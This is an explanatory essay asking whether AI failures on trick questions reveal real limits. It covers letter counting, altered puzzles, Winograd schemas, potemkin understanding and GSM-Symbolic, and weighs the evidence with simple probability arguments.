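# Are failures on trick questions a reliable guide to the limits of general-purpose AI?

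## What trick questions are and what is inferred from them

General-purpose AI systems can do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, writing computer code and summarising documents, whereas earlier AI systems each did one job. Researchers and members of the public often test them with trick questions, which most people find easy but which contain a trap. People tend to take a wrong answer as a sign of what AI cannot do. One trick question that spread across social media in February 2026 asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that most language models said to walk, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

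Mistakes like this attract attention because the same systems do well on much harder tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls this uneven performance "jagged". In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, while leading systems still failed at some basic tasks.

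### How a language model produces an answer

The core of these systems is a language model, an AI system trained on text. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. Further training steers it towards useful answers. The finished model takes a text and gives a probability to every piece that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

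The prompt is the text given to the model, including any instructions that come before the question. Someone typing into a chat assistant usually writes only part of it, and the company that runs the assistant writes the rest.

The software generally picks the next piece at random, choosing likelier pieces more often, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. One early pick can change everything the model writes after it, so the same question may get "walk" in one conversation and "drive" in the next. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, about three in ten people who try it will see a failure, and a tester who asks ten times will get ten right answers only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028).

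Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, a set of 100 brainteasers for language models, found this kind of wavering in practice. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the company Anthropic, was right in 74.3% of its answers but right every time on only 58% of the questions. (Tang describes ten runs of each question, though the totals in the paper, 300 answers to 100 questions, fit three.)

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without this training answers "sugar cube". The reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before answering "coffee bean". Some products let the user switch the steps on or off, so a test result for a model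 that answered without them may not hold for the same model with them switched on.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare systems. SimpleBench, for example, has 213 multiple-choice questions, including trick questions. Epoch AI explains in *SimpleBench* that a model's score is its average accuracy over five runs with a standard prompt.

### The trap in the question

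A trick question needs little knowledge or calculation, but its writer has designed it so that an obvious line of thought leads to a wrong answer. The cue is the noticeable detail that suggests that answer. Five kinds of trick question recur in tests of language models.

The shortest trick questions involve counting letters, such as "How many times does the letter r occur in 'strawberry'?" The answer is three, but the double r stands out and suggests two.

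An altered puzzle is a well-known puzzle with a change that makes its usual answer wrong. In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) has him ride out on Monday instead. Monday is three days after Friday, so there is nothing to explain, and an answer about a horse is wrong. The riddle's familiar form is the cue for that wrong answer.

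Other trick questions include an irrelevant detail. For example, a shelf holds twelve jars, five of them a little smaller than the rest. How many jars are on the shelf? The answer is twelve, but a solver may mistakenly subtract the five. Bengio and colleagues report that adding irrelevant information to mathematics problems can significantly lower models' accuracy.

Some trick questions depend on a hidden constraint, a fact that decides the right answer but is missing from the text. In one of Tang's questions, a boat needs repair, the repair dock is 100 metres along the shore, and the owner asks whether to walk or sail. The short distance is a cue to walk, and the hidden constraint is that the boat has to get to the dock. Hidden constraints do not always concern an object's location. Li and colleagues mention a nearby pharmacy that cannot fill the prescription, and another of Tang's questions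 is whether to search online for help with a dead internet connection.

The last type of trick question has a false premise. An example is "How many eggs does a cow lay in a week?" The wording calls for a number, but the right response is to reject the question.

The five kinds overlap and do not cover every trick question. Tang distinguishes 20 traps, including sarcasm that a model takes literally and nested negatives that it miscounts.

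### Questions that only look similar

People fail hard questions because they lack the knowledge or because the work is long. A contestant who fails to solve an Olympiad problem, for example, has usually not been misled. But someone who falls for the jars question will normally see the answer as soon as a friend points at the shelf.

Ambiguous questions have no single right answer, but they are harder to separate from trick questions than the definition suggests. Tang required every question in the set to have a factual answer, but a boat that needs repair may be unfit to sail, and its owner could sensibly walk over to arrange a tow. Fascendini and colleagues had the same difficulty. One of their altered riddles asks what is *not* full of holes and can still hold water, and any cup or bucket fits. They had planned to accept one intended answer per riddle, but while marking the responses they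 found other logically sound answers and accepted those too. That decision alone raised the human participants' score on the original riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%.

Before testing any model, Li and colleagues dealt with the problem by having five people judge each candidate scenario. They kept a scenario only if at least four of the five chose the same action. Even plain factual questions need a similar check. In *Introducing SimpleQA*, OpenAI estimated that its benchmark of factual questions had an error rate of about 3%, partly because some questions were ambiguous.

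In education, the phrase "trick question" has an older, looser meaning that can include ambiguous questions. Roberts (1993), in *An Empirical-Study on the Nature of Trick Test Questions*, collected definitions and then asked students which features mattered most. They gave the highest ratings to the writer's intention and the presence of several correct answers. The students could tell tricky statistics questions from others only slightly better than chance. A reader who calls the car wash question "just a trick" may therefore mean that it is unfair, rather than that it contains a trap.

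A trick question also differs from an input altered in ways a person would not notice. Tiny changes to a photograph's pixels can make an image-recognition program mislabel it, although a person sees the same picture. In text, someone can swap a letter for an identical-looking one from another alphabet. These changes leave the right answer the same, whereas "Monday" in the cowboy question is visible to any reader and changes the right answer.

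### Three conclusions from one wrong answer

Suppose a model tells the boat's owner to walk. People draw at least three different conclusions from an answer like that, often without distinguishing between them.

The most modest conclusion from a failure on a trick question is that one model gets one prompt wrong under one group of settings. Supporting it requires a record of the model, prompt and settings, and agreement on the right answer. Showing that the model errs regularly, and not just once by chance, requires asking the question several times.

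A bolder conclusion is that the model lacks a general ability, such as common sense or spatial reasoning. *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (2024), which tested models that are now several generations old, concludes from a series of straightforward questions that they have "significant limitations" in areas including logical reasoning, spatial intelligence and linguistic understanding. A single answer cannot support such a conclusion. It requires many questions that differ in topic and wording but all call on the ability, and grounds for setting aside other explanations, such as an unclear question or an unhelpful prompt. Specialists in testing use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The same paper reports that better-designed prompts could reduce some of the errors, which makes it harder to claim that the ability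 was simply absent.

People can also disagree about what the models lack. Tang thinks they know that a car must be present to be washed, but fail to use that knowledge when a short distance suggests walking. If Tang is right, this is still a general weakness, but a different one from ignorance of how the physical world works.

The strongest conclusion is that systems of this kind will always lack the ability. Wrong answers from existing models cannot establish this, however many there are, because the conclusion also covers models that nobody has built yet. Supporting it requires a reason to think that the cause is something all language models share and that further development will not remove. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) distinguish "fundamental" failures, which are usually intrinsic to the way language models are built, from weaknesses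 in particular fields and from answers that change with small variations in the question. Calling a failure fundamental is therefore a claim about its cause, which the wrong answer alone does not reveal.

Some people instead make an argument in principle. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, discusses a well-known one by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts this if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world outside it. But he points out that the argument then gives no basis for predicting how well a model will do on tasks that take place entirely in text, and answering a typed trick question is one of those tasks.

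Bowman also shows how easily a modest finding can be overstated. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added misleading text to the passages of a reading test. The best system they studied dropped from 81 to 39 out of 100, though the additions did not fool people. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages. Yet in 2020 an award-winning paper cited the 2017 result to support a statement about "current deep learning systems" in general. All of these systems are very old by the field's standards, but people can make the same mistake of generalizing from particular models' errors whatever the models' age.

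According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a philosophical study of benchmarks, a broader inference from a score depends on more intermediate inferences, each with its own conditions. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examines what justifies moving from one of these inferences to the next.

### The inference written out

The full inference goes from "this model answered a trick question wrongly" to "general-purpose AI has a lasting limit here, and the limit matters". It requires six assumptions, which the following sections examine.

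1. The failure recurs. The model goes wrong again when someone repeats the question, or rewords it without changing its sense.
2. The failure comes from a missing ability. Ability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, and performance is what it did on one occasion. The assumption is that a clearer prompt, other settings or room to write out intermediate steps would not have produced the right answer.
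3. People pass the same test. The evidence for this is a human baseline, the score of a group of people on the same questions, and the question-writer's own sense of what is easy is no substitute. If people fail as well, the model's answer is still wrong, but it no longer marks a difference between people and machines.
4. The choice of questions does not exaggerate the failure. Some test-writers keep a question *because* one or more models answered it wrongly, a practice called adversarial selection. A low score on such a set partly reflects the way the writers put it together.
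5. The failure carries over to ordinary work. Someone who uses the model to plan a trip or check a contract would meet mistakes with the same source, even though nobody has set a trap.
6. The failure persists in later models. Neither larger models nor new methods of training remove it, and developers cannot repair it by training on the questions that became famous without leaving the underlying weakness in place.

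## Why a wrong answer can reveal more than a high score

The case for trick questions is that a high score on an ordinary test can come from a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on usual questions without the ability that the testers want to measure. Suppose a system follows the rule "if the place is close, recommend walking". Its advice about bakeries, post offices and bus stops will be sensible, and on a test of such questions it will score as well as a system that works out what each trip is for. To tell the two systems apart, a tester needs a question on which the shortcut and the ability lead to different answers, such as the one about the boat that has to reach the repair dock.

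### Levesque's crocodile

The best-known example for this argument comes from *On our best behaviour* (2014) by Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Levesque asks whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase, a race over hedges and ditches. Hardly anyone has thought about this before, so people cannot answer from memory. They combine two things they know, that crocodiles have short legs and that the hedges are high, and conclude that it could not.

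Levesque saw that a program could also reach "no" by searching a large collection of text for crocodiles in steeplechases, finding none, and treating anything unreported as impossible. This shortcut gives the right answer for the crocodile, but it also gives "no" for a gazelle, which could probably clear the hedges. It therefore takes the gazelle question to expose the shortcut.

A strange question is revealing only if the tester suspects a particular shortcut and finds a case in which it fails. Such questions also become less useful as they become better known. Levesque's crocodile question became well known, so the web text used to train language models today probably includes it along with its answer.

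### One changed word

Levesque had already helped design a test on this principle. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed it as an alternative to Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They objected that a machine can get by in conversation on jokes and evasions. Their test asks short questions with two possible answers, so a machine cannot dodge them and a non-expert can mark them.

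A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words and contain a pronoun with two possible meanings. It is named after Terry Winograd, who published an example in 1972. The most famous schema begins with the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", the pronoun means the suitcase.

A program that always picks the first thing mentioned will answer "the trophy" for both versions of this pair, and one that always picks the thing nearest the pronoun will answer "the suitcase" for both. Each gets one version right and the other wrong, as does any other shortcut that ignores the changed word. Someone who knows that an object doesn't fit when it is larger than the space inside the container gets both right, because only the object can be too big and only the container too small.

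The two versions are an early example of paired questions, which are nearly identical but have different right answers because the writer changed one fact. Pairing also guards against the opposite shortcut, which is to always reject the obvious answer. A system that did this would do well on unpaired trick questions without understanding anything.

A program might still answer correctly from the changed word without understanding the sentence, and the designers tried to exclude schemas that allowed this. They rejected one in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since only the women could be pregnant and only the pills could be carcinogenic. They also rejected one in which a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. "Racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text, so they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.

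The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that guessed would average 50%. People score around 95%. Levesque and colleagues claimed that "doing better than guessing requires subjects to figure out what is going on".

### How language models passed the test

For several years the claim seemed to hold. Six systems entered a contest in 2016. The first round had 60 pronoun problems, which came mostly from published writing and lacked the paired structure. The best system scored 58%. The organisers' web page, also titled *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, records that they awarded no prize and did not hold the second round.

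Then progress came quickly. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) dates the first big advance to May 2019, when a system reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 schema sentences. By November another had reached 90.1%. The successful systems used language models trained on very large collections of text, then trained further on similar pronoun problems.

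Two of the test's three designers, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped write this account of its defeat. They and their co-authors concluded that the challenge had been easy for people and easy to mark, but had not been an adequate test of common sense. Their main regret was that the designers had assumed a machine would have to work out what a pronoun refers to the way people seem to, by using knowledge of sizes, motives and gratitude.

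They also found faults in the questions. Other researchers had shown that simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The word "repaired" goes with roofs far more often than with trees. But this flaw cannot account for much of the high score, because a program that solved those 37 by association and guessed the rest would average about 57%.

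Yanai Elazar and colleagues, whose work Kocijan and colleagues discuss, made a broader criticism. They blamed the models' high scores on lenient marking, leftover clues in the questions and knowledge that had leaked in from the training text. When they corrected for these, the models' performance fell significantly. Models that picked the right answer also often could not pick out the right reason for it.

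Kocijan and colleagues cite other errors, including nonsensical answers from the language models of the time, as evidence that common sense remained unsolved. Those models are now several generations old. The researchers' point about the test has held up better because it does not depend on any particular model. The test's designers had blocked the shortcuts they could think of, but nobody can list every shortcut a system might find in half a trillion words of text. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of something like this in 2011, predicting that engineers would find clever ways to solve this one kind of problem without solving understanding.

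When machines do well on a test, researchers can write a new one. AI researcher François Chollet has made this process part of a criterion for general intelligence in machines. Machines meet it only when people can no longer find tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines.

### Two experiments on high scores

While the Winograd challenge was still unsolved, researchers applied the same reasoning to systems that already scored well on other tests. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) chose a test in which a system reads a Wikipedia paragraph and answers questions about it. The test's F1 score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. The best system scored 84.7% and people scored 91.2%, so machines seemed to read almost as well as people.

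In the experiment whose result Bowman saw others overstate, researchers added a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. The sentence resembled the question but was about something else, so the right answer stayed the same. For example, if the question asked when a town's bridge opened, the added sentence might give the year another town's tunnel opened. The average score across sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%.

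A system that looks for the sentence sharing the most words with the question would fail in this way. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of such attacks, calls the systems "overstable", meaning that they did not react to small differences in wording that changed the sense. The original scores did not reveal this, because in ordinary paragraphs the sentence most like the question usually does contain the answer.

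Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen designed a more exact experiment in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They named the suspected shortcuts first and then wrote questions to detect them. The task was to decide whether one sentence guarantees the truth of another. A system might learn to answer yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This usually works, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not guarantee that the doctor paid the actor. The researchers also tested two narrower versions of the rule, in which the second sentence had to be an unbroken run of words from the first, or a complete phrase or clause within it.

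The researchers generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. The shortcut gave the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. They then tested four models trained for the task on a standard collection of examples. The strongest, Google's BERT, scored about 84% on the usual test. On the new pairs, the models were nearly always right where the shortcut worked, but where it failed, their scores were mostly far below the 50% expected from guessing.

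That lopsided pattern is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a low score would have been. A system that couldn't do the task would guess and get about half of each group right, while one using the shortcut would get near-perfect results on one group and very poor results on the other. McCoy and his colleagues also found that the models improved greatly after training on examples in which the shortcut failed, so the failure was not a fixed limit of the models. They had relied on the shortcut largely because their training examples had rarely penalised it.

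### When an exam made for people misleads

A history exam covers a tiny part of the syllabus, but examiners trust it because a student who does well on it probably knows the rest. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain this trust formally in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* and argue that it may not extend to language models.

Their explanation is that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, instead of seven, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a teacher needs only one or two examples to notice.

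For a concept such as the haiku, let X be the set of all relevant texts, including definitions, examples and poems that are not haiku. An interpretation f of the concept assigns each text in X a 1 if it is valid under that interpretation and a 0 if it is not. Only one interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might hold, and F_l is the set of all those that language models might have.

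A keystone is a minimal set of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation could answer without a mistake. In symbols, any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on every item in the keystone S must be f\* itself. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f\* on the whole keystone but differs from it on other items. Each item where they differ is called a "potemkin", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

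A keystone is therefore a valid test for models if F_l equals F_h or, under a weaker condition, if models have no misunderstandings that people lack. If models do have such misunderstandings, a model may pass the exam and still misunderstand the concept in a way that no examiner thought to check.

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such cases in seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They tested 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples of the same concepts, produce examples to meet given requirements, and edit examples. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its own line did not rhyme.

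| Task, after a correct definition | Potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

Guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 equivalent to guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 28% of the answers wrong, not 55%.

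They also asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to classify that answer. The overall incoherence score was 0.22 on the doubled scale, so the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04.

A further procedure needed no human graders. After a model had answered a benchmark question correctly, it wrote related questions, answered them and graded its answers. The share of grades that differed from what they should have been, again doubled, gave a potemkin rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. On this measure o3-mini scored 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1 0.50, although both had shown almost no conflict in the earlier procedure.

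How much this establishes depends on how people would do on the same tasks, which the experiment did not test. The argument is that people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. But many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet and would struggle to write one in correct metre. They would also count as having potemkin understanding on the writing task, unless a definition is too weak a test of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues considered that possibility and also required some correct classifications, but the models then did only modestly better on further questions.

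A different weakness of the automatic procedure is that it counts every conflict as a misunderstanding of the concept, although a model can also make a calculation error or misread its own question. The rates suggest that the models of 2024 and early 2025 could often explain a concept and then misapply it, but they do not show how much more often models did this than people.

The formal argument also favours the models, because it weakens the evidence from silly mistakes as well as from good exam results. When a person fails an easy question, others can infer a good deal, because human misunderstandings come in familiar patterns. An adult who believed that a car could be washed while it stayed at home would probably make many other mistakes about cars. If models misunderstand in unfamiliar ways, nobody can draw such inferences from a model's mistake.

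### Putting the argument as odds

A short calculation shows how far one wrong answer should move an opinion. Suppose that a system either has the ability in question or relies only on a shortcut. Odds compare the probabilities of the two explanations, so odds of 1 to 1 mean 50% each. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives:

odds of "shortcut only" after a failure = odds before × (chance of failing with only a shortcut ÷ chance of failing with the ability)

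As an invented example, suppose a system is equally likely to have the ability or only a shortcut. Systems with only the shortcut fail the question 90% of the time, and systems with the ability fail it 20% of the time. A failure is therefore 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely from a system with only the shortcut. After one failure, the odds of "shortcut only" are 4.5 to 1, so its probability rises from 50% to about 82%.

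The starting probability matters too. If other evidence had already lowered the probability of "shortcut only" to 10%, the same failure would raise it only to about 33%.

The chance that an able system fails is easy to overlook, but it can determine what we can conclude from a wrong answer. This table starts with even odds that a system is able or has only a shortcut, and assumes throughout that a system with only a shortcut fails 90% of the time.

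| Chance that an able system fails | Probability of "shortcut only" after one failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 95% |
| 20% | about 82% |
| 50% | about 64% |
| 80% | about 53% |

If systems with the ability still give the wrong answer 80% of the time, that answer is almost no evidence that the ability is missing. The rate could be that high because the question is ambiguous or because its cue misleads capable reasoners too. Tang explains the failures on the boat and car questions by saying that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. If "ability" means having the knowledge, and knowledgeable systems often fall for the cue, then a failure is weak evidence that the knowledge is missing.

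The same rule applies to right answers. With the original failure rates of 90% and 20%, a system with only a shortcut passes 10% of the time and an able one passes 80% of the time. A pass would cut the probability of "shortcut only" from 50% to about 11%, a bigger change than the failure produced. People who would treat a failure on such a question as serious evidence cannot consistently dismiss a pass.

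A failure sometimes reveals more than a pass. Suppose able systems fail a question 1% of the time, and systems that use only the shortcut fail it 10% of the time. If we start with a 50% chance that a system uses only the shortcut, a pass lowers that to about 48%, while a failure raises it to about 91%. Critics are right to be unimpressed by high scores and struck by a single mistake in this case, but it requires able systems to be almost perfectly reliable on the question.

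The history of the Winograd schemas fits this framework. In 2012 the designers thought that a system without understanding would do no better than guessing, so a score of 90% would have been strong evidence of understanding. By 2022 Kocijan and colleagues thought that such a system could do well after enough training on text and similar problems, which made the same score weaker evidence.

More questions help only if they provide separate evidence. Two failures with unrelated causes would multiply the odds by 4.5 twice, raising the probability from 50% to about 95%. Two rewordings of one question would add much less, since whatever misled the system the first time is likely to mislead it again. According to Song and colleagues, researchers usually begin with simple tests that expose a glaring failure, then run larger studies to find out how general it is.

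Tang's results show why the second step is necessary. All eight models failed three of the 100 brainteasers in every run and solved ten others every time. One category, questions about actions that defeat their own purpose, included questions from both groups. If the models just couldn't notice self-defeating actions, they should have had trouble with the whole category, so something about the individual questions must have mattered as well.

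Tang attributes the failures to "surface heuristics", or shortcuts in the sense used here. Putting odds on that explanation would require estimating how often able reasoners miss the same questions. People are the obvious group to test, but Tang had no formal human baseline and relied on the expectation that an average adult would answer correctly within seconds.

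## How trick questions produce wrong answers

Models get trick questions wrong for several reasons besides taking shortcuts. A model may lack information about a word's spelling, repeat a memorized solution, make an arithmetic mistake, or use a detail that the question's author meant it to ignore. These mistakes are evidence of different weaknesses, and some are not weaknesses in reasoning.

### Counting letters

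A language model receives text as a sequence of numbers, not letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the same pieces the model predicts when it writes an answer, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list.

Suppose a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", which are numbers 496, 675 and 15717 in its list. A person can count the r's by looking at the word, but the model receives only the three numbers, which don't show the letters in each token. To answer correctly, the model must have learned from other text that the first token contains one r, the second none and the third two, and it must then add 1 + 0 + 2.

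Training text contains information about spelling, for example in dictionaries and discussions of typing errors. But people seldom write out the letters of a common word, so a model is trained on far more text that uses "strawberry" than text that spells it out.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared letter counting with word counting by asking models how often a given letter or word occurred in a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model had five attempts at each of 20 tasks and passed a task if any attempt was correct. On the shorter paragraphs, GPT-4o passed every word task but only 15% of the letter tasks. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, passed 95% of the word tasks and 5% of the letter tasks. Malek and colleagues took the gap as a sign that tokens are part of the problem, since a token usually shows where a word is but not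 which letters are in it.

One weakness of the comparison is that a paragraph contains many more copies of a common letter than of most words. If a model handles each occurrence correctly 99% of the time, it will get a total of 5 right about 95% of the time, but a total of 50 only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Some of the gap may therefore come from having more items to count.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also reads text as tokens and succeeded in every letter task, so tokens don't make letter counting impossible. A model can count the letters in a word by first writing it out letter by letter, which usually makes each letter a separate token.

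A wrong answer about "strawberry" is therefore mainly evidence about the model's input. Someone who hears a word in an unfamiliar language may guess its number of r's wrong, but that doesn't mean they can't count. To check whether a model has trouble counting, a tester can ask it to spell the word first. If it correctly writes s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y and still answers "two", it had the letters and miscounted them. If it misspells the word, the problem was that it didn't know the spelling.

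The mistake also shows that a model may give a confident number when it has no good basis for one, which matters to users. But the difficulty is not a limit on AI in general, because splitting text into tokens is a design choice. Developers can build models that read single characters instead, though these models have many more pieces to process.

### Remembering the old answer

Altered puzzles cause a different kind of mistake. In a puzzle found on many websites, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

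The chameleons can't all become the same colour. A meeting either leaves the difference between the numbers of two colours unchanged or changes it by three. For all the chameleons to share one colour, the other two colours must both fall to zero, so the difference between those two must have been a multiple of three at the start. The differences on this island are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these is a multiple of three.

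Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15. There are now as many purple chameleons as yellow ones, so they can pair off until all 47 chameleons are maroon. The answer is now "yes", and finding it doesn't require thinking about multiples of three.

The researchers made similar small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles". All ten models they tested did worse on the easy versions than on the hard originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 79.4% to 17.5%. OpenAI's o3 did best on the easy versions, but its score still fell from 87.6% to 74.2%.

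A low score on the easy versions could mean that the models remembered the old solution or that they could not solve the new question. To help separate these explanations, four people in Malek and colleagues' study checked the models' answers for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. Of o1's 39 wrong answers, 32 contained them, and 22 of those gave almost exactly the old solution. For GPT-4o, 63 of 78 wrong answers contained them.

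Second, they rewrote 64 of the easy versions in a new setting with the same logic. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two clubs met, both switched to the third. A model that solves this version but fails the one about chameleons can do the necessary reasoning, so the familiar wording must have misled it.

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
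|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this part of the experiment did better in the new setting, by 5 (o3) to 19 points (GPT-4o), so memory of the original questions was doing some harm. But o1 still failed 41% of the rewritten questions, whose answers were supposed to be obvious. Memory may have interfered there too, since football fans who change clubs in pairs still resemble the chameleons in the original puzzle. Some of the questions may also have been less obvious than their writers thought. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

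*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) altered 25 well-known puzzles to make 149 versions with new answers. In one familiar riddle, a man calls his dog from across a river, and the dog reaches him without using a bridge or getting wet. The answer is that the river is frozen. In an altered version, it is hot and raining heavily. The man is soaked, but the dog crosses "without getting a single fur wet". The heat rules out ice, and the intended answer appears to be that the dog has no fur.

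The leading models were close to perfect on the originals. On the altered versions, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues inferred that the models were recalling solutions because their reasoning included ones that no longer fitted the question. This is weaker evidence of recall than a change of setting provides, because some of the altered puzzles are hard in their own right. The answer to the chameleon puzzle is obvious because the numbers of chameleons are equal, but the hairless dog puzzle introduces a new trick. The researchers also examined 50 pieces of reasoning from five smaller models and found many ordinary errors, such as drawing a conclusion that did not follow from a true statement.

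When the smaller models were then told not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information, their scores rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. The gain should have been much larger if recall had been the only problem and the models had been able to follow the instruction.

The clearest cases of recall show that a model can have an ability but fail to use it because a familiar question brings up a ready-made answer. Song and colleagues compare such failures to weak inhibitory control in people, meaning difficulty suppressing habitual responses. They class it as a fundamental failure, and one cause they discuss is that training to predict the next piece of text rewards completing familiar patterns.

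All language models learned to predict text, so they may all share this tendency, but its strength varies. GPT-4o solved 19.6% of the 97 easy versions, while o3 solved 74.2%.

### The same problem with different numbers

A puzzle changed to have a new answer tests whether a model detects the change. Researchers can also change a problem's names and numbers while keeping the same solution method. A solver who understands the method should do about equally well on every version, as long as the new numbers are no harder to calculate with.

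Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment of this type in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 different ways, which gave them 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models.

Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The small model Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to an average of 82.1%, and its scores on its best and worst sets differed by about 15 points. GPT-4o's average hardly changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the training text. They also proposed the much bolder hypothesis that language models were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead tried to copy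 steps from their training examples.

Critics objected first to the weight given to the variation between sets. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that chance alone produces a good deal of it. If a model has a probability p of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of N independent questions have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of

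√(p(1 − p) / N)

For Phi-3.5-mini, p is 0.821 and N is 100, which gives a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. Among 50 such sets, the best and worst would typically differ by about 17 points, so a gap of 15 is not unusual.

Another objection is that changing the numbers may make the arithmetic harder. A model can set up a sum correctly and then add wrongly, and models make more such errors with larger numbers. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues use as their illustration, a child has between 100 and 500 toys, but the original problem had 62. The analysis in ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of that problem's calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers near the original ones, and 82.1% of the time with the template's. That 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's whole drop in accuracy. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference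 was less than one point. Both estimates rest on a single template, so they show that harder arithmetic could explain a drop, but not how often it did.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the complete set and found that its numbers were systematically larger than the originals, though Mirzadeh and colleagues had said they closely matched the original range. Długosz and colleagues also reran the experiment on 20 of the models, all with publicly available weights, using a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others in every version. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, and half of those changes were no longer significant after allowing for the size of the numbers.

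Four new prompts also changed the eight worked examples given before each question. Some used different wording, and others asked for a short computer program, which leaves the arithmetic to the computer. For five of the eight models, the significant difference disappeared under all four. These models' methods were apparently not limited to the original problems.

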